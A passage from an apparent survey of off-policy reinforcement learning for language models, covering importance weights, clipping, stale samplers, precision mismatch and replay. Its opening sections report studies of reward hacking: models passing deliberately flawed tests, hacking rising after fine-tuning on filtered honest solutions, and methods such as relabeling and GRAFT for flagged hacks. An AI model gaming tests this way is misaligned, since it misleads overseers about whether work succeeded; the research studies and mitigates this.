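Even fine-tuning only on honest answers can increase hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini attempted programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and it hacked 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them without the system prompt. The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions without changing the prompt reduced hacking.

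The altered prompt made the sampler different from the learner, and the filter did not remove that difference. About half of the honest solutions still mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Fine-tuning gives every example a positive weight, so it pulled the learner toward this reasoning as well as the honest answers.

Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Still, every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt unchanged. Training on the final answers without the reasoning would help show whether the reasoning caused the increase. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers do not think this mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models.

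### Keeping flagged responses in the batch

Xiaomi used relabeling in a large training run for its MiMo-V2.6 models, setting the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before recomputing each group's statistics and advantages (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses throughout training. This result from a realistic setting is encouraging, but the figure excludes undetected hacks. Xiaomi also repaired exploitable tasks before and during training, so the low rate does not show how much relabeling contributed.

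Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, which leaves rewards unchanged and controls which parameters learn from flagged responses. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged ones update only the second, which the developer deletes after training. On the arithmetic puzzles, hacking fell from 4.7% before reinforcement learning to 1.6% with this method, even though the monitor recognized only one kind of hack.

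In the six simpler tasks, GRAFT produced less hacking than penalties did at every detection rate tested, down to 10% of detectable hacks, but it often performed worse on the intended task. It can also fail when the model produces only hacks while both sets of parameters are active, because the batch then contains no honest successes to learn from.

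## What goes wrong when samples come from an older or numerically different copy of the model?

A batch can be off-policy even if the system samples at temperature 1 and keeps every response, because the sampler may use older weights than the learner or run in different software.

Samples age in several ways. Many systems split each batch into parts and make one update per part, so the learner has changed by the time it reaches the last part. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) gives four updates per batch as typical. Asynchronous generation makes samples even older, and replaying stored responses can add hundreds of updates to their age.

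Engine mismatch arises partly because generation software produces one token at a time, while training software processes a whole response in parallel, often with different low-level routines (kernels). Mixture-of-experts models can magnify the difference. In these models, a router sends each token to the few highest-scoring of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different parameters.

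### Separating age from engine error

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by computing one extra probability, p_old, for each sampled token. This is the probability that the training software assigns with the sampler's old parameters. The log of the importance weight then splits exactly into two parts:

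log(p/q) = log(p/p_old) + log(p_old/q)

The first part, policy lag, comes from the learner's updates. The second, engine error, comes from numerical differences between the sampling and training software. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.51 with the same parameters, and the updated learner gives it 0.60. The weight is then 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, which is a lag factor of 0.60/0.51 ≈ 1.18 times an engine factor of 0.51/0.50 = 1.02.

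One experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, for 40 updates on arithmetic puzzles. With a sampler running at 8-bit precision, the engine error stayed near 0.02 nats per token. With a sampler frozen at its starting parameters, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold. Without correction, training reached 26.4% accuracy with the 8-bit sampler and 0.2% with the frozen one, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training.

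The lag does more damage than engine error because the bias it causes can compound. A biased update moves the learner further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. An engine error of constant size adds a similar bias to every update.

### What per-token weights leave uncorrected

Per-token weights correct the choice of token at each prefix, but the text before and after that token still comes from the sampler.

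Suppose a response consists of two choices, a method and an ending. The learner picks method A 20% of the time and method B 80% of the time. It finishes correctly 80% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. An older copy of the model generated the batch. It picked each method half the time and finished correctly 40% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B.

The true update to the logit of A is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.048. Per-token weights restore the 20:80 split between the methods, but the rewards still come from endings the older copy wrote. The update becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.016, so training makes A less likely because the older copy was bad at finishing it.

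The endings have a different problem, which is that prefix A makes up half of the batch instead of a fifth. Given A, the weighted update toward a correct ending still has the right average size.

| Update | True value | Per-token weights | Whole-response weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward choosing A | +0.048 | −0.016 | +0.048 |
| Toward a correct ending after A | +0.032 | +0.080 | +0.032 |
| Toward a correct ending after B | +0.200 | +0.125 | +0.200 |

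Whole-response weights correct all three updates. A response that uses A and ends correctly gets a weight of (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. One that uses A and ends incorrectly gets 0.13, and every response that uses B gets 1.6.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that per-token weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate objective, not of expected reward. In the surrogate, each token comes from the learner, but the text around it comes from the sampler. The surrogate is close to expected reward only when the learner and sampler are close over the whole response.

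### How the error grows with length

Hu and colleagues bound the difference between expected reward and the surrogate. For responses of T tokens, it is at most

2 · A_max · (Σ εₜ)² ≤ A_max · T² · K

where A_max is the largest possible advantage and εₜ is the largest total variation distance between the two copies' next-token distributions at position t. K is the largest KL divergence at each position, averaged over positions.

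The bound grows with the square of the response length because each token raises the chance that the learner would have written a different prefix, and also adds another choice that a different prefix can affect. For a response of 1,000 tokens with a maximum advantage of 1, the bound is below 1 only if K is less than a millionth of a nat. When rewards are 0 or 1, expected reward can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for long responses.

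*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, gives tighter bounds that grow with T^1.5 and with T. Both depend on the largest KL divergence at any single token. All of these bounds are upper limits, so the actual error may grow more slowly.

Whole-response weights have no such bias if the probabilities are exact, but their variance can be enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability ratio of 1.01, the response's weight is about 21,000. This is an extreme case because every ratio is above 1. If half were 1.01 and half were 0.99, they would nearly cancel, giving a weight of about 0.95.

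Larger random deviations cause trouble even when they average out. Suppose each token's weight is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, independently of the others. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 1.01 for one token and again about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response. By Kish's formula, 21,000 such responses would be equivalent to about one response from the learner. Li and Liu (2025) describe the same trade-off in general form, where per-token weights give a bias of order T² and whole-response weights give a variance that can grow exponentially with T.

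### An exact test on short sequences

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, measured the bias of per-token weights without sampling error by summing over every possible sequence. The sequences had six tokens from a vocabulary of four, so there were only 4,096 of them. One copy of the model was nearly uniform, and Siboni made the other by adding random noise to its logits. Siboni then compared the gradient of PPO's objective without clipping, which uses per-token weights, with the exact gradient of expected reward.

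With the largest noise and a reward that depended only on the last token, the angle between the two gradients was 78 degrees (cosine 0.20). With a reward spread over the sequence, it was 18 degrees (cosine 0.951). Including the weight of the whole prefix made the direction exact in both cases, but for the last-token reward it also raised the mean squared error of the estimated improvement in reward about tenfold.

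PPO's estimate of that improvement had a bias below 0.0003 for the last-token reward, so checking the predicted reward would not have shown that the direction was wrong.

A wrong mix of prefixes is probably less dangerous for language models than it was in this test, where the cosine was 0.20. The test gave every prefix its own parameters, so a wrong mix directly changed the direction of the update, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prefixes. When Siboni trained a model with half a billion parameters on a similar last-token reward, full prefix weights did worse than PPO in all ten runs.

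The prefix mattered more when the reward made the correct ending depend on the opening. In that setting, raising the prefix weight to the power 0.1 improved average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO, with gains in all 16 runs. The full weights improved it by only 0.1 points. A small correction for the prefix can therefore be useful even when the exact correction is too noisy.

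### The staleness cliff

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) tested how long a sampler can go without new parameters. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 300 updates on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each update used fresh responses from a frozen sampler and per-token weights capped at 2.

When the learner was copied into the sampler every 96 updates, all three runs ended at about 86% accuracy. When it was copied every 192 updates, all three runs reached about 81%, then collapsed between updates 185 and 190, just before the refresh. The refresh then copied the damaged learner into the sampler, and the runs ended at 47% to 61%. Runs with a refresh interval of 288 updates also failed near update 190, so the collapse depended on the sampler's age, not on the refresh.

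Pan calls this a staleness cliff because training looked healthy for the first 150 updates. Between refreshes, the KL divergence between learner and sampler grew roughly exponentially, as one would expect if a larger lag makes the lag grow faster.

#### Cooling the sampler

Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.8 prevented the collapse at an interval of 192. The learner stayed at temperature 1, and the system computed the weights using the recorded probabilities of the cooled distribution. Pan calls this decoupled cooling. It still targets expected reward at temperature 1, although the cap leaves some bias for tokens that the cooled sampler rarely draws.

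The table gives average accuracy over the last five evaluations for two runs per setting.

| Refresh interval | Sampling temperature | Learning rate | Runs that collapsed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 192 | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 of 2 | 60.5% |
| 192 | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 192 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 82.4% |
| 192 | 1.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 78.9% |

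A lower learning rate also prevented the collapse, but the model learned less in the same number of updates. Pan argues that cooling helps because the cooled sampler mostly draws tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability, and the weights of these tokens change more slowly. At update 110, the KL divergence was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token with cooling and 0.12 to 0.13 without it.

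Pan then tested a larger model, with seven billion parameters. At an interval of 192, it began to fail after about 120 updates without cooling and about 180 with it. Pan therefore predicted that an interval of 144 would be too long without cooling but safe with it. In two pairs of runs, both uncooled models failed before the first refresh, and both cooled models passed it. The cooled models ended at 92% and 93%, and the uncooled models at 68% and 81%. Testing a prediction gives stronger evidence than explaining a result afterward, although one cooled model failed temporarily late in the second cycle and recovered after the next refresh.

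Cooling the sampler did not always prevent collapse. With 288 updates between refreshes, the smaller model failed at every temperature tested, and temperatures below 0.8 were no better. On harder problems with twice the learning rate, cooling only delayed the collapse. Without importance weights, all three runs with a sampler at temperature 0.8 collapsed, even with a refresh every 96 updates. All the experiments used one model family and ran for 300 updates.

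### Training for 1,024 updates between refreshes

Tian and colleagues went much further with Mu-GRPO, which runs four rounds of generating a large set of responses and making 1,024 updates on them. Standard GRPO would refresh the sampler 1,024 times over the same 4,096 updates.

Their first attempts show how leaving the prefix uncorrected causes harm. With PPO's usual bounds on the token ratio, 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but the model learned less. With wider bounds of 0 and 5, the model made strong progress early on, then collapsed. The collapse involved responses with negative advantages in which the learner had made at least one token extremely unlikely, with a ratio below 0.0001.

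Masking only those unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the other tokens after the first unlikely one did. If all other ratios are close to 1, a ratio of 0.0001 makes everything after it 10,000 times less likely under the learner than under the sampler. A later token can still have a ratio of 0.9 and receive almost its full update, so the learner keeps changing how it would continue text that it would almost never write.

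Mu-GRPO keeps the wide bounds but drops any negative-advantage response that contains such a token. The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per refresh | GRPO, 1,024 updates | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
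| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Mu-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average. Tian and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, which favors runs with large swings in accuracy and hides any later decline. Still, comparing the last two columns gives strong evidence that old responses remain useful if the update handles them carefully. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, never refreshing the sampler during the 4,096 updates lowered accuracy only from 48.0% to 45.7%.

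#### Why the limits differ so much

The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness because it ignores how far each update moves the learner. Li, Zhou and Lan plotted the size of the total parameter change against the learning rate times the number of updates, and found that runs at two learning rates followed the same curve. Pan cites a related result by Song and colleagues that instability grows with staleness times learning rate. An interval that is safe in one setup may therefore be unsafe in another with a different learning rate, batch size or loss.

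The update rule also affects stability. When Pan used a version of Mu-GRPO's rule with a refresh every 192 updates, both runs were stable without cooling, but they ended at 83.7% on average, two points below the cooled runs.

Ordinary asynchronous training uses much fresher samples than these experiments did. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates on responses about four updates old, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for 1,450 updates on responses about eight updates old. Both runs stayed stable. The larger run used routing replay, in which the learner reuses the experts that the router chose during generation.

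Both also discarded responses on which the learner had drifted too far from the sampler. Without this filter, the smaller model's accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, while the filtered run kept improving. Experiments of 300 updates, like Pan's, could be too short to show this effect.

### Numerical precision

Switching from BF16, the 16-bit number format most large models use, to FP16, another 16-bit format, can reduce engine mismatch at its source. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, so rounding errors near 1 are eight times smaller in FP16. FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers, so very small gradients can round to zero. Training software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

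Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that switching both the training and inference programs to FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should eventually enable it to solve nearly all of them.

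In BF16, GRPO without a correction for engine mismatch peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training with plain whole-response weights reached about 99%. FP16 reduced the mismatch, so these weights varied much less and this exact correction became practical for responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. All the methods tested performed almost equally well in FP16, which suggests that engine mismatch had caused most of the differences between them in BF16.

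FP16 also made training more stable for a mixture-of-experts model with all three algorithms tested. Generating in the 32-bit format FP32 while training in BF16 was also stable, but generation was nearly three times slower.

Engine mismatch can also leave the model optimized for the wrong software. Importance weights estimate the gradient for the model as the training software runs it, but users usually get answers from the generation software. Qi and colleagues point out that the best parameters for one may not be the best for the other. Making the two programs compute the same probabilities avoids this problem, while weighting does not.

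### Does engine error stay constant?

The engine error in Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments barely changed over 40 updates, but it can grow in longer runs. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in *Beyond Precision*, the mismatch between the two programs rose at around update 300, when accuracy collapsed.

Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. The learning rate would not have this effect on rounding noise that did not depend on the parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training can move the parameters into a region where the model amplifies small numerical errors. They also report that switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their test, which limits how far Qi and colleagues' result generalizes.

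Other factors could explain part of the effect. A model trained at a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many updates to move as far, so it may be more stable partly because it has trained less. Zhang and colleagues' measure of mismatch also adds up differences over a whole response, so it can rise when responses get longer even if the error per token stays the same.

Their remedy is to start with the normal learning rate and halve it at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. They set the interval to 1.8 times the number of updates before response length suddenly rises. In models with four and eight billion parameters, this kept training stable and raised peak accuracy. It also avoids slowing learning early on, when training is still stable.

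### Replay adds a second selection

A replay buffer contains responses from many earlier versions of the learner, so their distribution differs from the current learner's. Mixture weights can account for these versions if their probabilities are available. Prioritized replay changes the distribution again by drawing some stored responses more often than others, which requires a further weight.

In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set each response's priority to the absolute value of its reward plus a small constant. When failures earn zero, this rule mostly replays successes. Their method, FreshPER, also multiplies the priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is the number of updates since generation and τ is usually 500. They draw responses in proportion to priority raised to the power 0.6, so with τ = 500, a response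 500 updates old is drawn about 55% as often as a new one with the same reward.

The results show why age matters. The table gives the best score in each run.

| Task | No replay | Priority by reward | Priority by reward and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Sokoban puzzle, score from −1 to 3 | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
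| Visual navigation | 27.0% | 25.0% | 63.0% |

Replay without the age factor did worse than no replay on all four tasks, but adding the age factor made replay better than no replay on all of them. Both replay methods made two extra updates for each new batch, so comparing them isolates the effect of the age factor. Some of the gain over no replay may come from those extra updates.

The best value of τ also depended on the task. In Sokoban, raising it from 500 to 1,500 eliminated the benefit. In a text version of the navigation task, 1,000 worked best.

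Ma and colleagues correct for selection with the weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · Pᵢ))^β

up to a common factor, where N is the size of the buffer, Pᵢ is the chance of drawing response i, and β starts at 0.4. At that value, a response drawn four times as often as average gets a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.25, so it has 2.3 times the average influence.

If β were 1, the weights would cancel the priorities on average, including the preference for recent responses, so every stored response would have equal expected influence regardless of age. This would correct for how responses are selected from the buffer, but not for the mismatch between the buffer and the learner. The age factor works because the correction is incomplete, so it should be viewed as a deliberate choice to use less old data, not as a way to make the update unbiased.

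### Warning signs that came late or failed

In Pan's runs, the KL divergence between learner and sampler, which developers often monitor, did not reliably warn of failure. In runs with importance weights whose temperature was not lowered, it passed one nat per token 9 to 42 updates before accuracy fell. In two runs at temperature 0.7, it passed that level 16 to 27 updates after accuracy fell. It never exceeded 0.43 in another failed run, where a controller raised the temperature during training. Extrapolating its early growth did not distinguish the runs that later failed from the rest.

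Accuracy tests can also miss a failure. Pan evaluated models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. One uncooled seven-billion-parameter model recovered on this test within ten updates of its collapse, but after the next refresh, most of its sampled responses reached the length limit and training reward stayed below 0.2 for the whole cycle.

The measured divergence also depends on which text is used to measure it. In two runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li, Zhou and Lan saw accuracy fall below its starting level while the KL divergence on the sampler's responses still looked normal. The learner had started writing text that the old sampler almost never produced, so the sampler's responses did not show the problem. On the learner's own responses, the share of the divergence that came from tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.001 rose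 from at most 14% before the collapse to about 90%. Generating a small test set from the current learner would expose this kind of failure, but would require some extra computation.

The effective sample size was a more useful signal in the same model, but it gave no early warning. The effective sample size of the token weights fell below half at update 11, the same update at which training with capped weights began to depart from on-policy training. Refreshing the sampler whenever it fell below half raised final accuracy from 0.5% to 36.6%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, but one of the three runs still collapsed.

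Response length was the earliest warning sign. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to at least 3,000 around update 100, some 200 updates before the four-billion-parameter model collapsed. But both models tested belong to the same family, and responses can also get longer because a model is learning to solve harder problems. A sudden increase is therefore a reason to check for mismatch but doesn't prove it.

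## How well do clipping, capping and masking control the bias?

Most corrections for off-policy batches use a ratio of two probabilities for the same token. PPO's clipping uses such a ratio to limit how far the learner moves on one batch, while an importance weight uses one to correct for the fact that a different policy generated the sample. The formulas look alike, but a system can limit the learner's movement and still leave all of the sampler's bias in place.

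### Clipping limits movement

The documentation of verl separates the two jobs by using a third probability for each token besides q and p. This is p_old, which the training software computes before the first update on the batch. With r = p/p_old, training maximizes

(p_old / q) · min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The factor p_old/q corrects for the sampler, and the clipped part keeps p close to p_old.

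If a system recomputes p_old but leaves out the factor p_old/q, clipping has no effect with one update per batch, because p still equals p_old when the system computes the gradient, so r is 1 for every token. The update doesn't use the sampler's probability at all. In the three-answer example at temperature 0.5, the logit of the rare correct answer C therefore gets +0.017, the same as without any correction, instead of +0.060. Further updates on the same batch move r away from 1, and clipping then starts to act, but it responds only to how far p has moved from p_old.

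Some systems skip the recomputation and use q in place of p_old. Clipping then treats the gap between sampler and learner as if training had already moved the learner that far. In the example, the wrong answer A has a negative advantage and a ratio r of 0.77, which is below the usual lower bound of 0.8. The correct answers B and C have positive advantages and ratios of 1.53 and 4.6, which are above the usual upper bound of 1.2. Clipping therefore drops all three from the gradient, and the learner learns nothing from the batch.

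Marek and Ryabinin compared corrections, using the sampler's recorded probabilities in every ratio. PPO's clipping and DAPO's version, which has a slightly higher upper bound, kept training stable when the sampler received new parameters only every 64 updates. With either method, training collapsed when the sampler ran at 8-bit precision or had noise added to its parameters. This fits the purpose of clipping, which is to limit the large ratios that arise when the learner has changed since the samples were drawn. Numerical errors produce large ratios even without such a change.

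### What capping and masking do to a rare correct answer

Importance weights do correct for the sampler, but C's weight of 4.6 makes the estimate noisy, which is why many systems cap or mask such weights. With the group mean as the baseline, the expected update to C's logit has three parts, apart from the usual factor (G − 1)/G:

| Weights | From draws of A | From draws of B | From draws of C | Total |
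|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.013 | −0.023 | +0.070 | +0.060 |
| Capped at 2 | +0.013 | −0.023 | +0.031 | +0.020 |
| Masked above 2 | +0.013 | −0.023 | 0 | −0.010 |

Capping removes more than half of what draws of C contribute, which leaves the update barely better than no correction. Masking removes all of it, which is worse for C than no correction. Each success of B still lowers C's probability and nothing raises it again, so training makes a correct answer less likely.

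The result depends on the threshold. Marek and Ryabinin report that the masking method IcePop keeps weights between 0.5 and 5 by default. All three weights in the example fall in that range, so the update would be exact.

If the baseline is fixed at its average value, capping reduces the variance of the update to C's logit to a fifth of its uncapped value. The capped estimate then has a smaller mean squared error than the uncapped one in batches of up to about 115 responses to the prompt, but its bias accumulates over updates.

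#### The baseline stops being harmless

Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update when the average weighted score is zero. Han and Hu show that this average is zero with exact weights but generally not once a system caps, masks or clips them. In the example, the average weighted score for C's logit is −0.051 with the cap and −0.09 with the mask, so any nonzero constant in the reward changes the average update to that logit.

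With masking, for instance, C's update is −0.030 without a baseline, −0.010 with the group mean as the baseline, and +0.006 with the learner's true expected reward of 0.4. The baseline is a constant that should have no effect, but here it changes the sign of the correct answer's update.

Han and Hu propose a different target for altered weights, the covariance between the reward and the weighted score. This covariance doesn't change when every reward rises by the same amount, and it equals the policy gradient when the weights are exact. For whole-response weights, subtracting the group mean is enough to estimate it without bias. This result applies to the three-answer example because the example involves a single choice. Subtracting the group mean has already removed the drift there, and the remaining error comes from the cap or mask reducing C's credit.

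Subtracting the group mean does not remove the bias when token weights are capped or masked. In the earlier example with sound and flawed plans, choosing "so" or "hence" does not affect the reward, but the sampler at temperature 0.5 picks "so" 94.1% of the time instead of 80%. The exact weights are 0.85 for "so" and 3.4 for "hence". After the sound plan, the average update to the logit of "so" should be zero, but without a correction it is +0.071. Capping the weights at 2 reduces this to +0.033, but masking weights above 2 raises it to +0.080, because it discards every "hence".

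The updates after the flawed plan have the opposite sign, but they do not cancel these because they apply to a different prefix. Han and Hu derive the general form of this error, which is the covariance between a response's reward and the sum of the average weighted scores along its prefixes.

#### An update that moves a finished learner

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) examines whether an off-policy update would leave the best possible model unchanged, for updates that multiply each response's score by a single weight and by its reward minus a baseline. Without a KL penalty, such an update leaves that model unchanged only if the weights are proportional to the exact whole-response weights, at least on responses whose reward differs from the baseline.

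Capping can bias the update even when the learner always succeeds. Suppose the learner no longer gives the wrong answer A, and instead gives two correct answers, B 75% of the time and C 25%. The batch still comes from the old sampler at temperature 0.5. With exact weights, the expected update is zero. With weights capped at 2, it is +0.051 for B's logit and −0.051 for C's, so the learner moves toward the correct answer that the old sampler gave more often.

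A KL penalty offers a way to avoid the bias without importance weights. If the reward includes the penalty, every response to a prompt has the same penalized reward under the best model. Subtracting the group's mean penalized reward then makes every advantage zero, whichever model generated the responses. The penalty also changes the target, because the best model under it still gives some probability to wrong answers. Cao and colleagues also show that shifting the baseline by a constant can be used to make off-policy learning conservative about responses that the data rarely covers. In off-policy learning, the baseline therefore affects what the system optimizes as well as reducing noise.

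### Score centering

Score centering removes drift by subtracting the average score at each prefix. Let f(w) be the weight that the system actually uses, such as the smaller of w and 2. The average weighted score at a prefix is

s̄ = Σ q_v f(w_v) s_v, summed over the possible next tokens v

Replacing f(w)s with f(w)s − s̄ makes the average under the sampler zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are exact, s̄ is already zero, so the replacement changes nothing.

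Without weights, the average score for a token's own logit under the sampler is q_v − p_v. Subtracting this average changes the score from 1 − p_v to 1 − q_v when the sampler draws the token, and from −p_v to −q_v otherwise. The new scores average to zero under the sampler, so constant rewards produce no expected update at any prefix. For the word "so", the scores 0.2 and −0.8 become 0.059 and −0.941.

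The correction is feasible because it sums over possible next tokens, not complete responses. But storing every next-token probability would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and fill in the rest with the learner's probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Storing 32 worked equally well in their tests, and training time stayed within 1% of the other methods.

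Centering does not restore the credit that rare tokens lose. C still gets +0.017 without weights and +0.020 with a cap of 2. Centering leaves only the covariance between rewards and scores under the sampler, and a sampler that seldom draws C provides little evidence about C.

#### Low precision and old samples

Marek and Ryabinin tested corrections on the same REINFORCE loss with group-centered rewards, making one update per batch. In one series, they added fixed random noise to the sampler's parameters in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training with capped token weights was stable with the least noise, but collapsed after about 180 updates with more noise and after about 40 with the most. At the highest noise level, the only stable runs used score centering, alone or with caps or masks.

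They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with progressively coarser arithmetic in the sampler. With 8-bit numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also stored the sampler's KV cache (its intermediate results for earlier text) in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates and training with masked weights failed later. Score centering ended at 52% accuracy and capped weights at 51%. In the harshest setting, which used a cruder 4-bit format for the cache, centering reached 30%, capped weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

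These results are good evidence that drift causes much of the instability, because centering removes drift without weighting any token. They are weaker evidence about which method to use in ordinary training. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that differences between methods would appear within a few hundred updates. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the other methods ran with default thresholds. With mild mismatch, the best methods performed about equally well.

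Centering alone worked less well with old samples. When the sampler received new parameters only every 64 updates, centering combined with capped or masked weights gave the best results. Once the learner has moved far from the sampler, the credit given to each token has to change, and the weights partly make that correction.

### Training the sampler instead

The centered score, 1 − q_v for a drawn token, is the sampler's own score. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) build on this connection in *Sampler Replay*. They argue that the sampler's expected reward is the right target because users get their answers from the sampler, often at reduced precision. With that target, the batch is on-policy, but the generation software cannot compute gradients, so the training software has to approximate them.

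Aghajohari and colleagues record values inside the sampler and substitute them into the learner's calculation, so the learner computes the gradient at the sampler's values. They prove that substituting only the final logits gives exactly the same gradient as score centering over the full vocabulary. The full method also substitutes the sampler's hidden states, which are the vectors passed from one layer to the next, and its choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models.

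A direct test of the benefit used a small model whose sampler had fixed noise in its parameters, so the sampler's true gradient could be computed. In the first layer, the cosine similarity with that gradient was 0.76 for the full method, 0.49 for replaying logits alone, and 0.37 for score centering with capped weights. Matching only the final probabilities therefore leaves substantial errors in the gradient of earlier layers.

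On Sokoban puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit cache solved 55.9% of validation problems after 600 updates with replay, compared with 45.6% with score centering. The replay version also gave less weight to tokens whose hidden states differed most between sampler and learner. This weighting is a heuristic, and its threshold ranged from 0.0001 to 0.3 across experiments. In the 30-billion-parameter model, replay only matched score centering, and it collapsed without the weighting. Replay must also store hidden states, which can take up 370 gibibytes for 256 responses of 8,192 tokens, but overlapping the transfers with other work kept training about as fast as with score centering.

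#### Should centering be combined with capped weights?

Marek and Ryabinin recommend combining capped weights with centering whenever the learner can move far from the sampler between refreshes. But Aghajohari and colleagues found that adding capped weights to centering slowed learning in their four-billion-parameter models and stopped the 30-billion-parameter model from improving at all.

The choice of target model explains part of the disagreement. If users will get the low-precision sampler, weights pull the update away from the right target. An old sampler is different because it won't be deployed. In Aghajohari and colleagues' tests with 64 updates between refreshes, neither score centering nor Sampler Replay worked without extra weights. This is consistent with Marek and Ryabinin's finding that weights improved centering on old samples. But extra weights shrink the updates, as a lower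 learning rate would, and that alone could stabilize training. The choice of target also doesn't explain why capped weights improved score centering in a small model with an 8-bit sampler.

### Caps that depend on the token's probability

A fixed cap treats a weight of 2 the same way for every token, although it can mean very different things. A token's probability can easily double from 0.01 to 0.02 through rounding, but a token with a probability of 0.9 under the sampler cannot double at all. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects with the identity

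w = p + (1 − p) · e^d

where d is the difference between the log-odds that the learner and the sampler give the token (log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). In their measurements of engine mismatch, the spread of d hardly depended on the token's probability. They therefore cap e^d at a single value, 1 + λ, which turns into a cap on the weight of

1 + λ(1 − p)

Yu and colleagues call this calibrated importance sampling (CIS). With their default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for answer C but only 1.023 for a token with a probability of 0.99. C's update rises from +0.020 with the fixed cap to +0.037. This example makes the method look slightly better than it should, because it involves a temperature mismatch and they calibrated the rule on numerical errors.

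They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token mask (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Whole-response mask | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
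| FP16 arithmetic | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average in all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, similar to the variation between runs. The token mask did better than the fixed cap in two of the three models, so the harm that masking does to C doesn't show that masking is generally worse than capping. A mask also discards tokens to which the two programs assign very different probabilities, and these tokens may carry more numerical error than information.

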